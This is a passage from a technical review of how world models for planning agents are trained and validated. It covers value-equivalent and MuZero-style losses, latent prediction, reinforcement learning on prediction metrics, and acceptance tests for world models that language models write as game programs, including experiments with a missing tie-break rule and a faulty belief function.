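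$$\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \lVert \mathcal{T}_\pi v - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \rVert,$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is the update computed with the learned model. If none of the functions depends on the pattern of the wall, errors in the wall cost nothing.

A model can give the correct expected value for a task and still be wrong about what will happen. Suppose a robot tosses a cup that lands on a shelf half the time and on the floor half the time. The shelf is worth 10, the table 5 and the floor 0. A model in which the cup always lands on the table gives the correct expected value of 5, although the cup never lands there. If the robot has a second task, keeping the table clear, for which the shelf and floor are worth 1 and the table 0, the true expected value is 1 but the model's is 0. Only the true probabilities give the correct expected value for both tasks.

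Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, and that with finitely many states and actions, a sufficiently varied collection of them leaves only the true model. They also prove that maximum likelihood can select an imperfect model even when an exactly value-equivalent one is available.

Experiments compared value-equivalent models with maximum-likelihood models on three tasks: moving between four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. The models had limited capacity and were trained on data from random actions, and a policy was then learned from each. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was most restricted. But the tasks were small, and the designers could choose suitable functions for each.

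### MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained a model on similar principles at a much larger scale. Their system, MuZero, encodes an observation into a hidden state and updates that state for each action it considers. At every step it predicts the reward $r$, the value $v$ and the policy $\mathbf{p}$, which gives a probability for each action. Its loss at time $t$ is

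$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}_t^k)\right],$$

plus a penalty on large network weights. Here $k$ counts the steps of the rollout, with $K = 5$. The target $u$ is the reward that the agent received. The value target $z$ is the final result in a board game, or in an Atari game the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest. The policy target $\pi$ comes from a tree search that uses the model itself.

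No term in MuZero's training loss requires it to reconstruct an image, so its hidden state can omit anything that doesn't affect its predictions of reward, value and policy. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that had the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the human level, compared with 1,921% for the previous best system.

An agent can play well even if its model cannot accurately evaluate every plan. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, and compared the returns their models predicted with the true returns. The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and the error grew as a policy departed from those that had collected the training data. MuZero's search still worked because its learned policy steered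 it towards familiar actions, for which the model was more accurate. A planner that searched more freely would rely more on the model's inaccurate predictions.

### Value-aware losses in random environments

MuZero's model is deterministic. Its loss causes a less obvious problem if the model instead samples a random next state. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, study a family of losses that includes MuZero's. The simplest target is the squared difference between expected values,

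$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s} \sim q}[V(\hat{s})] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}[V(s')]\right)^2.$$

Designers often compare the value of one state sampled from the model with the value of one recorded state. Besides a term that doesn't depend on the model, this adds the variance of the model's own values to the loss, so training pushes the model towards false certainty.

The sticking door shows how far this can go. Suppose an open door is worth 10 and a shut one 0, and the model chooses a probability $q$ that the door opens. The average squared difference between a sampled value and a recorded one is

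$$100\left[0.75(1-q) + 0.25q\right].$$

The true model, with $q = 0.75$, has a loss of 37.5. A model in which the door always opens has a lower loss, 25, even though it predicts an expected value of 10 instead of the correct 7.5. Voelcker and colleagues fix this by drawing several samples from the model and subtracting an estimate of the model's variance, which is $100q(1-q)$ here, from the loss. The corrected loss is lowest at $q = 0.75$.

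Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on seven simulated tasks with a humanoid and a dog. With a stochastic model and a MuZero-style loss, the correction clearly helped on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. The corrected loss is suitable for training the model, but learning the value of each individual state needs a separate loss. They also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can give correct one-step expected values even in a random environment.

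Value-based losses also provide little information early in training. If the agent has never found a reward and its value function is zero everywhere, every model that predicts zero reward gives the same Bellman updates. Many designers therefore add a second loss that trains the model to predict its own latent states.

### Predicting the next latent state

An encoder $\varphi$ turns an observation $x$ into a code, and a network $f$ predicts the code of the next observation $x'$. A common loss is

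$$\left\lVert f(\varphi(x), a) - \mathrm{sg}[\varphi(x')] \right\rVert^2.$$

The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, treats the next code as a fixed target, so the encoder can't reduce the error by moving that target towards the prediction. This loss provides a training signal at every transition, with or without a reward, and doesn't require the model to reconstruct the wall.

The encoder can collapse, giving every observation the same code. The stop-gradient changes training but does not rule this out. A term that spreads the codes out, like LeWorldModel's, can prevent collapse, but it doesn't determine what the codes contain. An encoder could record the wall in detail and omit the ball, producing varied, predictable codes that are useless for catching the ball.

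Predicting rewards as well makes this less likely. Wei and colleagues cite a proof that a latent state trained to predict both the next latent state and the reward can contain everything an optimal policy needs. The proof covers one reward function, and a different reward may depend on information the latent state omits.

Latent prediction can also conflict with value prediction when the outcome is random. Suppose the ball is equally likely to go left (code −1) or right (code +1), and both outcomes are worth 10. A pit at code 0 is worth nothing. The single code that minimizes expected squared error is 0, the code for the pit, so the planner would compute a value of 0 instead of 10. The value of the average code equals the average value for every possible mixture of outcomes only if the value function is a linear function of the code plus a constant.

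Despite this conflict, the latent prediction loss can be necessary. Voelcker and colleagues found that one of their value-aware losses trained stably without latent prediction, but the humanoid agent learned almost nothing useful until they added it.

### One objective for the model and the policy

All of these methods still train the model on one objective and the policy on another. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2022), in *Mismatched No More*, use a single objective for both. They run the policy in the learned model $q$ and maximize the discounted sum of a modified reward,

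$$\tilde{r} = (1-\gamma)\log r(s,a) + \log\frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{q(s' \mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, which must be positive, and $p$ is the real environment. The second term penalizes transitions that the model generates more often than the world does. Since $p$ is unknown, a classifier learns to tell real transitions from generated ones and estimates the ratio. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's true expected return. An improvement to either the model or the policy therefore raises a guaranteed minimum.

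The model that maximizes this objective overestimates the probability of high-return trajectories when the environment is random. As with the return-weighted likelihood, it assigns each trajectory a probability proportional to the true probability times the return. For a door worth 10 when open and 1 when shut, it again predicts that the door opens 97% of the time. In a one-step version of the objective, this model has an average log return of 2.23 and a penalty of 0.18 for differing from the true probabilities. The difference, 2.05, is the logarithm of the true expected return, 7.75. The true model has no penalty but scores 1.73 because its average log return is lower.

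Optimism can speed up learning. In a 10 by 10 grid with random movements, the method learned faster than an ordinary algorithm with a perfect model of the grid, because in the optimistic model the random movements went towards the goal. The optimistic models also sped up learning on some similar tasks and did not slow it on dissimilar ones. The distortions were easy to see in simulated robot tasks. In one, the model predicted that a puck would move towards the robot's gripper before the gripper touched it.

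The guarantee is harder to keep on larger tasks. It requires a perfect classifier, and the classifier term in the policy's reward discouraged the agent from exploring. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore removed that term for the robot tasks, so the model and policy no longer shared an objective. The simplified method roughly matched MBPO, a strong likelihood-based method, on three locomotion tasks and beat it on all four manipulation tasks in another benchmark. These results are better evidence for the new way of training the model than for the joint objective.

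### Reinforcement learning on prediction metrics

A designer can also start with likelihood and then train on a measure that is closer to the model's use. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, do this for world models that generate text or video token by token. The model first learns by maximum likelihood. It then generates several predictions for each recorded state and action, and a program compares each predicted state $\hat{s}'$ with the recorded one $s'$. The reward is

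$$R = \pm D(\hat{s}', s'),$$

where $D$ is a metric such as accuracy or image error, and the sign makes a better prediction earn a higher reward. Training raises the probability of predictions that beat the group's average, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Wu and colleagues used language models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to predict the next state in 31 text games. The smaller model also predicted which items on a web page would change after an action such as a click. A separate video model predicted how scenes would look as a real robot arm moved objects on a tabletop. The table compares each model before and after reinforcement learning. In the text games, the smaller model received a reward designed for the task, while the larger one received a simple reward for a fully correct answer.

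| Test | After likelihood training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Text games, 1.5B model, all transitions | 32.9% correct | 63.2% correct |
| Text games, 1.5B model, state unchanged | 38.9% correct | 83.7% correct |
| Text games, 1.5B model, state changed | 24.2% correct | 33.8% correct |
| Text games, 7B model, all transitions | 51.8% correct | 65.5% correct |
| Web pages, F1 score for predicted changes | 49.9% | 65.1% |
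| Web agent using the model, tasks completed | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| Robot video, perceptual error (LPIPS, lower is better) | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| Robot video, repetition rate | 48.6% | 9.9% |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of real changes that the model predicts. LPIPS compares images using features from a neural network. The video gains took only a few hundred training steps, whereas about 150,000 further steps of likelihood training lowered the LPIPS error only to 14.5. Avoiding repeated frames explains only part of the improvement, because resampling the original model until it produced a video without repetition still gave an error of 14.4.

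The game results show that even plain accuracy, when averaged, can hide the important cases. The overall scores imply that nothing changes in about 59% of the test transitions, and these account for almost nine-tenths of the smaller model's gain. A model that always copied the current state would get all of these transitions right but be useless for planning. The 7-billion-parameter model slightly beat GPT-4 overall, 65.5% to 64.8%, but GPT-4 did better on transitions where the state changed, 51.6% to 40.3%.

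Image metrics have the same weakness as reconstruction. A missing ball changes only a small part of each frame, and a frame can closely resemble the recorded one while breaking a physical law. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics do not fully capture what users want, and suggest rewards for obeying physical rules and staying consistent over time. When they trained versions of the video model on five different metrics, each version generally did best on the metric it was trained on, so a designer also needs to test the model on other measures.

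Rewarding exact matches can also train a model to be certain when the outcome is uncertain. The average reward equals the probability the model gives to the recorded outcome, not the logarithm of that probability, so for the sticking door a model scores better by claiming certainty than by giving the correct 75%. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits this effect. Certainty does no harm in a deterministic game, where only one outcome is possible, but a planner that has to prepare for a stuck door needs the model to predict both outcomes.

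Wu and colleagues found a possible sign of such narrowing in the video model. After reinforcement learning, its first attempt was better than the best of five attempts by the original model. But when each model made 100 attempts, the original model's best was better. The ThinkWorld and text world models described earlier also receive rewards for matching recorded outcomes, so the same test would be useful for them.

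### What competence at many goals requires

The value-equivalence results suggest that a sufficiently varied set of tasks leaves no shortcut around learning the true environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result from the agent's side. They consider agents that can pursue sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or choose between several such sequences. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent's choices can reconstruct each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

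$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both involve pushing the sticking door 100 times, but one is to have it open at most $k$ times and the other is to have it open more than $k$ times. The agent signals its choice with its first action. A competent agent chooses "more than" if $k$ is 60 and "at most" if $k$ is 90. It switches near $k = 75$, which shows that the door opens on about 75% of pushes. Goals with more pushes give a more precise estimate.

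Accuracy here means a small absolute error in each transition probability. With $n = 101$ and a failure rate of 10%, the error for the door is at most 6.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the bound is 0.47 points, almost five times the event's probability. A model that treated the event as impossible would be within this bound, but its log-likelihood would be minus infinity the first time the event occurred. The theorem therefore shows that broadly competent agents need predictive knowledge, but it doesn't show that they need a model with a high likelihood or accurate probabilities for rare accidents.

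The theorem also does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The main result assumes a deterministic agent that sees the full state, and an environment with fixed rules and finitely many states, each reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and environments that they can only partly observe. It also shows that the agent needs competence at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

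Neither result depends on how the agent was trained. A value-based method could produce the necessary knowledge if it trained the agent on enough different goals. Likelihood is attractive because no one has to list those goals in advance.

Likelihood training also suits environments where the agent cannot see everything. For example, if a robot measures its position but not its velocity, a model has to infer the velocity to predict the next positions well. Rajkumar and colleagues trained a likelihood-based model on this kind of partial measurement. With limited data, it made smaller long-range prediction errors than the methods they compared it with, and it controlled four complex simulated robots with competitive accuracy. Such sensor readings contain much less irrelevant detail than images.

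### Adding observation prediction to a language-model agent

A designer can also use likelihood as a secondary loss for an agent that does not plan with a separate world model. Training a language-model agent on recorded sessions normally means increasing the probability of its action tokens. The designer can add a term for the observations that followed:

$$-\sum_{i \in \text{actions}} \log q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{observations}} \log q(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

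where $x_i$ is a token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The agent then learns what its actions do, and every step provides a training signal even if the task's reward comes only at the end.

Observations can easily outweigh actions in this loss. If a click takes 20 tokens and the resulting web page takes 2,000, the page accounts for 99% of the terms when $\lambda = 1$, and many of those terms come from menus and advertisements. A $\lambda$ of 0.01 would give the two parts about equal weight. The designer could also score only the parts of the page that changed, as Wu and colleagues did for their web model. Their web agent completed more tasks with the improved model, but the model was a separate component, so the result is only indirect evidence for adding the loss to the agent itself.

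### Matching the target to the tasks

For a single fixed task with frequent rewards, training on a value-based loss and latent prediction makes good use of limited model capacity. The designer should keep the planner close to actions covered by the training data, and collect new data as the policy changes. If the task depends on outcomes that a program can check, a good alternative is to train on likelihood first and then use reinforcement learning on those outcomes, as long as the metric counts real changes separately from transitions where nothing changes.

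When there are many known tasks, the designer can train one model on all their rewards and value functions. This saves the most capacity when the tasks depend on the same few variables. As the tasks become more varied, the model has to represent more of the environment, and the advantage over likelihood shrinks. A practical compromise is to train a shared model by likelihood on all the data, then fine-tune a copy for each task that needs greater accuracy.

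Likelihood is the safest starting point when future tasks are unknown. In the grid experiment in the previous section, colour was irrelevant until a new task used it to mark a hazard, and a model trained only on the first task's values could have discarded it. Broad data is as important as the loss, because a model can't learn about situations missing from its data, whatever the target. The designer should also keep the original model and data after any fine-tuning.

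Rare accidents are a reason for caution, however many tasks a model is used for. Return-weighted likelihood and the joint objective make good outcomes look more likely than they are, and a reward for exact matches can eliminate less common outcomes from the model's predictions. A planner that has to avoid accidents should get its probabilities from a model without these biases.

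## Accepting a world model written as a program

Engineers usually accept a world model written as a program once it reproduces every transition in a sample of recorded play. Aguilar Martín showed in July 2026 that a program can pass this test and still lose games, because the sample came from random play and the program lacked a rule that matters mainly in good play. Neural world models have a similar problem when a low average error hides a mistake on a rare event. In a program, though, the mistake can be a single missing rule, so we can calculate how often a test will miss it.

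### From written rules to a search planner

A language model writes the program from the game's rules and a few recorded random games, then repairs it until it passes every test made from those games. Lehrach and colleagues used five recorded games. They kept several versions of the program and usually repaired one that already passed many tests or had been through few repairs.

A planner, typically Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses the finished program to choose moves. From the current position, MCTS tries a move, simulates the rest of the game and records the result. It repeats this hundreds of times, giving more trials to moves that have done well, and then plays the move it tried most. It runs the program to simulate each move, so it searches whatever game the program describes.

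Two systems from 2024, WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, already worked much like this. Lehrach and colleagues describe WorldCoder as keeping a tree of candidate programs inferred from recorded play and choosing which to improve next. GIF-MCTS used a similar method and selected its actions by tree search. Lehrach and colleagues extended the approach to two-player games with hidden information.

Leaving the search to a planner improves play. Aguilar Martín had a small language model write a program for Connect Four, and Monte Carlo tree search using that program won 29 of 30 games against the same language model choosing its own moves.

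A program that passes every test on the record may be less accurate on new data. In Bargaining, a negotiation game with hidden information, the programs of Lehrach and colleagues passed all their tests but were 98.3% accurate on new transitions, some of them from games played by strong players. In a harder version, where the record never showed the hidden information, the functions for inferring it also passed every test but were right in only 67% of new cases.

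### Small games where the test is enough

Aguilar Martín first looked for programs that passed the test but failed in the planner's searches, and found none. The games were a larger tic-tac-toe, a little-known board game called Trike, and army5x5a, a small chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues' study. Two language models received the full rules and 40 random games, and each wrote five programs per game. Of the 30 programs, 23 passed. Those 23 were at most 0.8 percentage points less accurate on the states that MCTS visited than on the random games.

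Ordinary tic-tac-toe is small enough to check completely. A program that had passed the sampled test was also correct on all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 possible moves, apart from a convention about finished games that a planner never uses.

The random sample was sufficient here because random players encounter nearly everything that matters in these games. Programs with mistakes that could mislead the planner also made mistakes on the sample. The larger games have too many positions to check them all, so for those games this is only an observation about the states tested.

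### A tie-break that random play rarely reaches

To make the test fail, Aguilar Martín needed a rule that random players seldom trigger and good players often do. None of the five extra rules tried in Connect Four met this requirement, because every rule that strongly affected play also decided at least 12% of random games.

Army5x5a was more suitable because good players make its games last longer. When MCTS played both sides, 43% of games reached the 100-move limit, compared with 3% of random games. A game that reaches the limit with both generals alive is normally a draw, but Aguilar Martín added a tie-break that gives the win to the player with more pieces. The tie-break decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%). According to the paper, it also decides about half of games between competent players, which is hard to reconcile with the 43% that reached the limit.

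A program without the tie-break predicts every board correctly and gets only the final result wrong. In a game of 100 moves, it can therefore predict 99% of transitions correctly and still get the winner wrong. On the states that the planner searched, the program's accuracy was at least 98%. But the planner treats a game that reaches the limit as a draw, so it may not avoid losing a piece shortly before then.

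To measure the damage, Aguilar Martín wrote by hand a version of the game that differed only in lacking the tie-break. A planner using this version played against one using the true rules. The table also includes programs that a language model wrote. A draw counts as half a win.

| Program used by the planner | Games | Score against the true rules |
|---|---|---|
| True rules | 2,400 | 0.495 |
| Handwritten, no tie-break | 2,400 | 0.404 |
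| Language model, incomplete rules, passed the test | 1,080 | 0.345 |
| Language model, complete rules, passed the test | 2,400 | 0.471 |

The missing rule lowered the score by 0.091 points per game, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.065 to 0.117. The reduction ranged from 0 to 0.19 points across the 20 repetitions of the experiment.

When the language model wrote the program from the incomplete rules, nine of 20 attempts passed the test, and none of those nine had a tie-break in its sample. In ten other attempts the sample contained a tie-break, and the test rejected every program. The last attempt failed because of unrelated mistakes. The nine accepted programs lost 0.154 points per game relative to a fair match, compared with 0.024 for programs written from the complete rules. The tie-break alone doesn't explain the whole 0.154-point loss, so the accepted programs may have had other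 faults too.

This is strong evidence that the failure can happen, but not that it happens often. Aguilar Martín designed the study's tie-break rule to come up rarely in random play but matter in good play, and does not claim that most games have such a rule.

### How many games a test needs

The test rejected the faulty program whenever a recorded game triggered the tie-break, so its reliability depends on how many games it checks. Let $r$ be the chance that one random game triggers the missing rule. One game misses the rule with probability $1-r$, and $N$ independent games all miss it with probability $(1-r)^N$. In that case the program passes and costs the agent an average of $\kappa$ points per game, which Aguilar Martín calls the play cost. If any of the games triggers the rule, the program fails the test and does no harm. The expected harm is therefore

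$$\text{expected harm} = \kappa\,(1-r)^N.$$

For the tie-break, $r$ is about 0.025 and $\kappa$ is 0.091.

| Random games checked | Chance of missing the rule | Expected harm, points per game |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.055 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |

Lowering the chance of a miss to 1% takes 182 games. With only the five games that Lehrach and colleagues recorded, the chance of missing such a rule would be 88%, so their method relies on the written rules being complete. Only new games count towards $N$, because rerunning the program on the same 40 games after every repair does not raise the chance of finding the rule.

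A faulty program is less likely to pass a larger test, but one that passes is just as harmful. If the program passes 200 games without the tie-break, it still loses 0.091 points per game. The formula also applies only if engineers require a perfect score. Some of the rejected programs were 99.9% accurate and would have passed if engineers had accepted anything above 99%.

According to the formula, a rarer rule is more dangerous because the test is more likely to miss it, but a rarer rule usually also matters less. Aguilar Martín proves that planning with the faulty program lowers the expected score by no more than the probability that the planner's search reaches the program's error at least once during a game. The proof compares two planners that use the same random numbers, one with the true rules and one with the faulty program. They behave identically until a search reaches the error,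 and after that their results can differ by at most one point.

If a planner's searches reached the missing rule no more often than random games do, the loss in play would be at most $r$, and the expected harm at most $r(1-r)^N$. For a test of 40 games, that is at most about 0.009 points, however rare or common the rule is. The tie-break does more harm because good players reach the move limit far more often than random players do. When Aguilar Martín raised the limit from 30 to 100 moves, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share for MCTS stayed between 18% and 28%.

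For this reason the paper treats the play cost as constant when the move limit changes. Separate measurements gave 0.112 at 30 moves and 0.091 at 100, so the assumption is reasonable for this game. The play cost would have to be measured again for another game.

### Wrong beliefs about hidden information

A program for a game with hidden information also needs a belief function, which takes what a player has observed and returns the hidden states that are still possible. Transition accuracy cannot test this function, because each recorded transition contains the full state, not just what a player could see.

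Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the written rules omitted that restriction, the language model's program still had 100% transition accuracy, but its belief function was right in only 18% of cases.

Engineers can test the belief function separately on observations from recorded games, but random games may never reach the situations where the function is wrong. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show how serious this problem can be.

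In Beacon, each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and has to make eight safe moves. A player of type 0 must play 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and a player of type 1 must play 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Any other move loses immediately. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, and a player who guesses right wins if the opponent guesses wrong. Guessing is easy for a competent player because the opponent's first move reveals their type.

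Aguilar Martín then wrote a belief function that is correct throughout the game except in the final round, where it reverses the opponent's type. A random player has an even chance of losing at every move, so the average random game lasts two moves, and only one in 65,536 reaches the final round. The test checked the belief function 8,156 times in 2,000 random games and found no mistakes. A planner using the faulty function lost all 1,200 games against a planner with the correct one. When both planners had the correct function, all 1,200 games were draws.

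One game by a competent reference player is enough to expose the error, because competent players always survive to the final round. Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with such a game, and the test found four mistakes in 8,190 checks. With random games alone, it would take about 196,000 games to have a 95% chance of reaching the final round even once.

Beacon is an extreme case, and natural games can be much safer. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, a player can face only 12 distinguishable situations, and 80 random games have a more than 99.7% chance of covering all of them. In Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game, the deepest situations arise from repeated raises. Good players mostly avoid these situations by folding or calling, so random players saw nearly everything that good players saw.

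### Testing with competent play

A test that includes competent games also gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose an engineer finishes the program, then draws $N$ new games and finds that it makes no mistakes on them. If a new game of the same kind had a probability $\mu$ of exposing an error, the program would have passed with probability $(1-\mu)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\mu N}$. Setting $e^{-\mu N}$ to 0.05 gives a 95% confidence upper bound on $\mu$ of about $3/N$, or 0.15% for 2,000 random games.

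For Beacon, this bound is correct but useless, because it applies to random games and the planner reaches the error in every game. If 100 of 200 test games come from the reference player, a perfect score limits the chance of an error in one of that player's games to about 3%. The guarantee does not cover players with a different style.

The simple bound does not hold if the language model has already used the games to repair its program, because the program may have been fitted to those games. Aguilar Martín derives another bound for that case, which depends on the program's length. For a program of 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, this bound guarantees nothing until the test has about 7,000 games. The test needs far fewer games if they are drawn after the last repair.

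Checking transitions in competent games also takes fewer games than measuring whether the planner loses. An engineer would need about 460 games with each program to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.495 to 0.404. If the tie-break decided one competent game in ten, 29 games would have a 95% chance of including at least one such game, and a single wrong transition proves the program wrong when the game is deterministic.

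A competent player is hard to find before there is a reliable program. Aguilar Martín's reference player searched for moves using the true rules, which an engineer working on a new game may not have as code. Records of expert play could be used instead. The agent can also play the real game with its unproven program and check each prediction against what happens, although a wrong program may lead it away from the situations that would reveal the error.

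Another option is to search systematically for a state in which the program is wrong. In Beacon, a search that explored the deepest states first found the error after 17 states. It was unusually quick because every unsafe move ends the game, which leaves only one path to follow. In most games the number of paths grows exponentially. The search also needs a correct reference to compare the program with.

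### Adding examples and completing the rules

When a test exposes a missing rule, the obvious fix is to show the language model transitions where the rule applies. Aguilar Martín tried this for the tie-break in several ways, with a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4. A fair match scores 0.50.

| Given to the language model | Examples of the tie-break | Final transition accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
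| Incomplete rules, random games | 0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Incomplete rules, competent games | About 2 | 99.96% | 0.28 |
| Incomplete rules, games played with the faulty program | 3 to 11 | 99.4–99.7% in two of three rounds | 0.28–0.42 |
| Incomplete rules, invented positions | 115 | 91.6% (smaller), 0.4% (larger) | 0.35, 0.05 |
| Incomplete rules, positions from real games | 54 | 95.9% (both) | 0.35, 0.42 |
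| Complete rules, invented positions | 115 | 100% | 0.53 |

None of the programs written from incomplete rules contained the tie-break rule. Only the one in the first row got a perfect test score, so in the other rows, examples of the rule at least revealed that something was wrong. When the rule was stated in words, the language model wrote a correct program on its first attempt.

The scores are rough because each comes from one program and 30 or 40 games. The score of 0.28, for example, has a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.43. The code is better evidence because it either includes the tie-break or doesn't.

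A larger experiment had the same outcome. Aguilar Martín gave the two models between 40 and 200 games, with fresh games after every repair, so the rule had many chances to appear. All 120 programs lacked it. However, the error messages never showed the correct result, so the models could hardly have learned the rule from them. Twelve more attempts with corrected messages also failed. Nine of these ended with a program that was about 99.9% accurate and got only the tie-break transitions wrong.

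The models seem to have translated the written rules into code and treated them as complete. In a small trial, Claude Sonnet noticed the unexplained results but still decided that declaring a draw "already matched the specification". Three attempts with Qwen3-Coder also failed to recover the rule. The rest of the evidence comes from one family of models, and Aguilar Martín accepts that stronger models or better agent software may succeed. Telling the model that the rules may be incomplete might also help.

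*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of removing the written rules altogether. Its main test world is a simulated software project in which technical debt gradually causes bugs. On a set of cases designed to exercise each part of the rules, a program that a language model wrote from the rules was right every time, while programs written only from recorded transitions were right 43% of the time. Two larger models from other families did no better, with 33% and 43%.

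Schwoebel and colleagues blame the data, since random actions rarely build up enough debt to show how it causes bugs. But Aguilar Martín's models had examples of the missing rule and still did not use them. So an engineer may need both more informative examples and a better description of the rules. If the source of the rules is available, completing the description is the more reliable fix.

### Choosing informative transitions

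An agent that can act in the environment can look for evidence that random play would miss. Schwoebel and colleagues listed 108 possible versions of the rules for their software project and had an agent choose the action for which the remaining versions' predictions differed most. The agent identified the true version after an average of 11.2 transitions. With random actions, two of the five hidden versions remained unidentified when the budget ran out. This method works only if the true version is on the list, so it would not have found a tie-break that nobody had thought of.

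In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) select informative transitions from existing recordings of Atari games. They score transitions higher when objects appear, disappear or touch, or when an event such as a death occurs. A language model then writes a simulator from the selected transitions and a short description of the game.

This selection gave mixed results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game with many special cases. Dong and colleagues measured how often each simulator predicted the player's exact next position in new random play. Compared with random data, selected transitions raised this rate from 22% to 35% for one language model and from 12% to 31% for another, but lowered it from 52% to 46% for a third.

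None of these simulators could have passed a test that demands 100% accuracy. Dong and colleagues instead keep the candidate that predicts best on recordings they held back. This guards against a program that has merely memorized its examples, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare rules. If the held-back recordings come from the same kind of play, such rules will seldom come up in them either.

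Better predictions did not always lead to better play either. In 56 comparisons between sources of predictions, the more accurate source led to a better result in 16, a tie in 28 and a worse result in 12. In the main comparison on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Mind-Studio program predicted the result of the chosen action correctly 49% of the time, while the two alternatives did so at most 2% of the time. The planner reached five of eight goals with all three. It also reached five when it used the real game as its simulator, so the planner was probably the limiting factor.

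### What verified code guarantees

Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it has the right inputs and outputs, runs without errors, and never breaks a declared invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as a backlog never being negative. A second language model can also compare the program with the rules. Schwoebel and colleagues call the result verified code but note that the checks do not establish that the rules are correct. When a weak language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, but none was right in every case. A program without the tie-break would also pass, because declaring a draw breaks no invariant.

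When the program matches the rules, planning with it works as well as planning with the rules. In the software project, a planner that looked three steps ahead scored 7.5 over 12 steps with either the program or the rules. A simple strategy without a world model scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8. Planning with a language model that predicted each next state directly scored 0.0, but that planner looked only two steps ahead, and some of the model's replies may have been unreadable rather than wrong.

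This is one small world with a complete description. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, accuracy fell from 100% for worlds with four interacting rules to 53% for eight and 15% for sixteen. An ordinary acceptance test would catch most errors of that size. Larger models can probably handle more rules.

Recorded play can also be too easy a test of whether a program is exact. A program that looked up the most similar stored transition reproduced all eight of Schwoebel and colleagues' test rollouts but got only 30% of the specially designed cases right. Choosing among programs that all fit the record may therefore require other criteria, such as the simplicity and replay checks used on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

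Engineers without a correct reference can have a language model write several programs independently and compare their answers. Across 30 programs, the majority answer was always right, so any program that disagreed with it was wrong. But programs written from the same incomplete rules will probably share an omission. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, all of them would have wrongly declared a draw at the move limit, and comparing them would have missed the error.

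Outside games, acceptance tests take other forms. Li and colleagues' survey of text world models describes one system in which a testing agent tries unusual cases while a second agent inspects the resulting changes. Another system stores its state in a database and checks conditions before and after each action. Li and colleagues conclude that every such check is specific to its domain and that there is no general standard for a correct environment.

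## Choosing among programs that reproduce every recorded transition

A program can reproduce every recorded transition by storing the record. It looks up the current state and action in a table and returns the recorded next state, but it makes no prediction for pairs that aren't in the table. Its transition accuracy on the record is 100%, and so is that of a program with the true rules. The two therefore have the same likelihood on the record, and an engineer needs some other reason to choose between them.

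New transitions will reveal when a program is only a lookup table, but they may be hard to collect. Many programs are also harder to classify because they combine general rules with memorized exceptions. The previous section described a program that looked up the most similar stored transition and still reproduced every rollout in a test set.

### Minimum description length

Minimum description length (MDL) takes the program's size into account. Imagine sending the recorded next states to someone who already has the starting states and the actions. You first send the program $P$, then whatever the receiver needs to correct its predictions. MDL picks the program with the smallest total,

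$$L(P) + L(D \mid P), \qquad L(D \mid P) = -\log_2 q_P(D),$$

where $L(P)$ is the length of the program in bits and $q_P(D)$ is the probability it gives to the data. The second term is the negative log-likelihood, so MDL is likelihood with a charge for the program. A lookup table gains nothing from perfect fit, because it only moves the data from the second term into the first.

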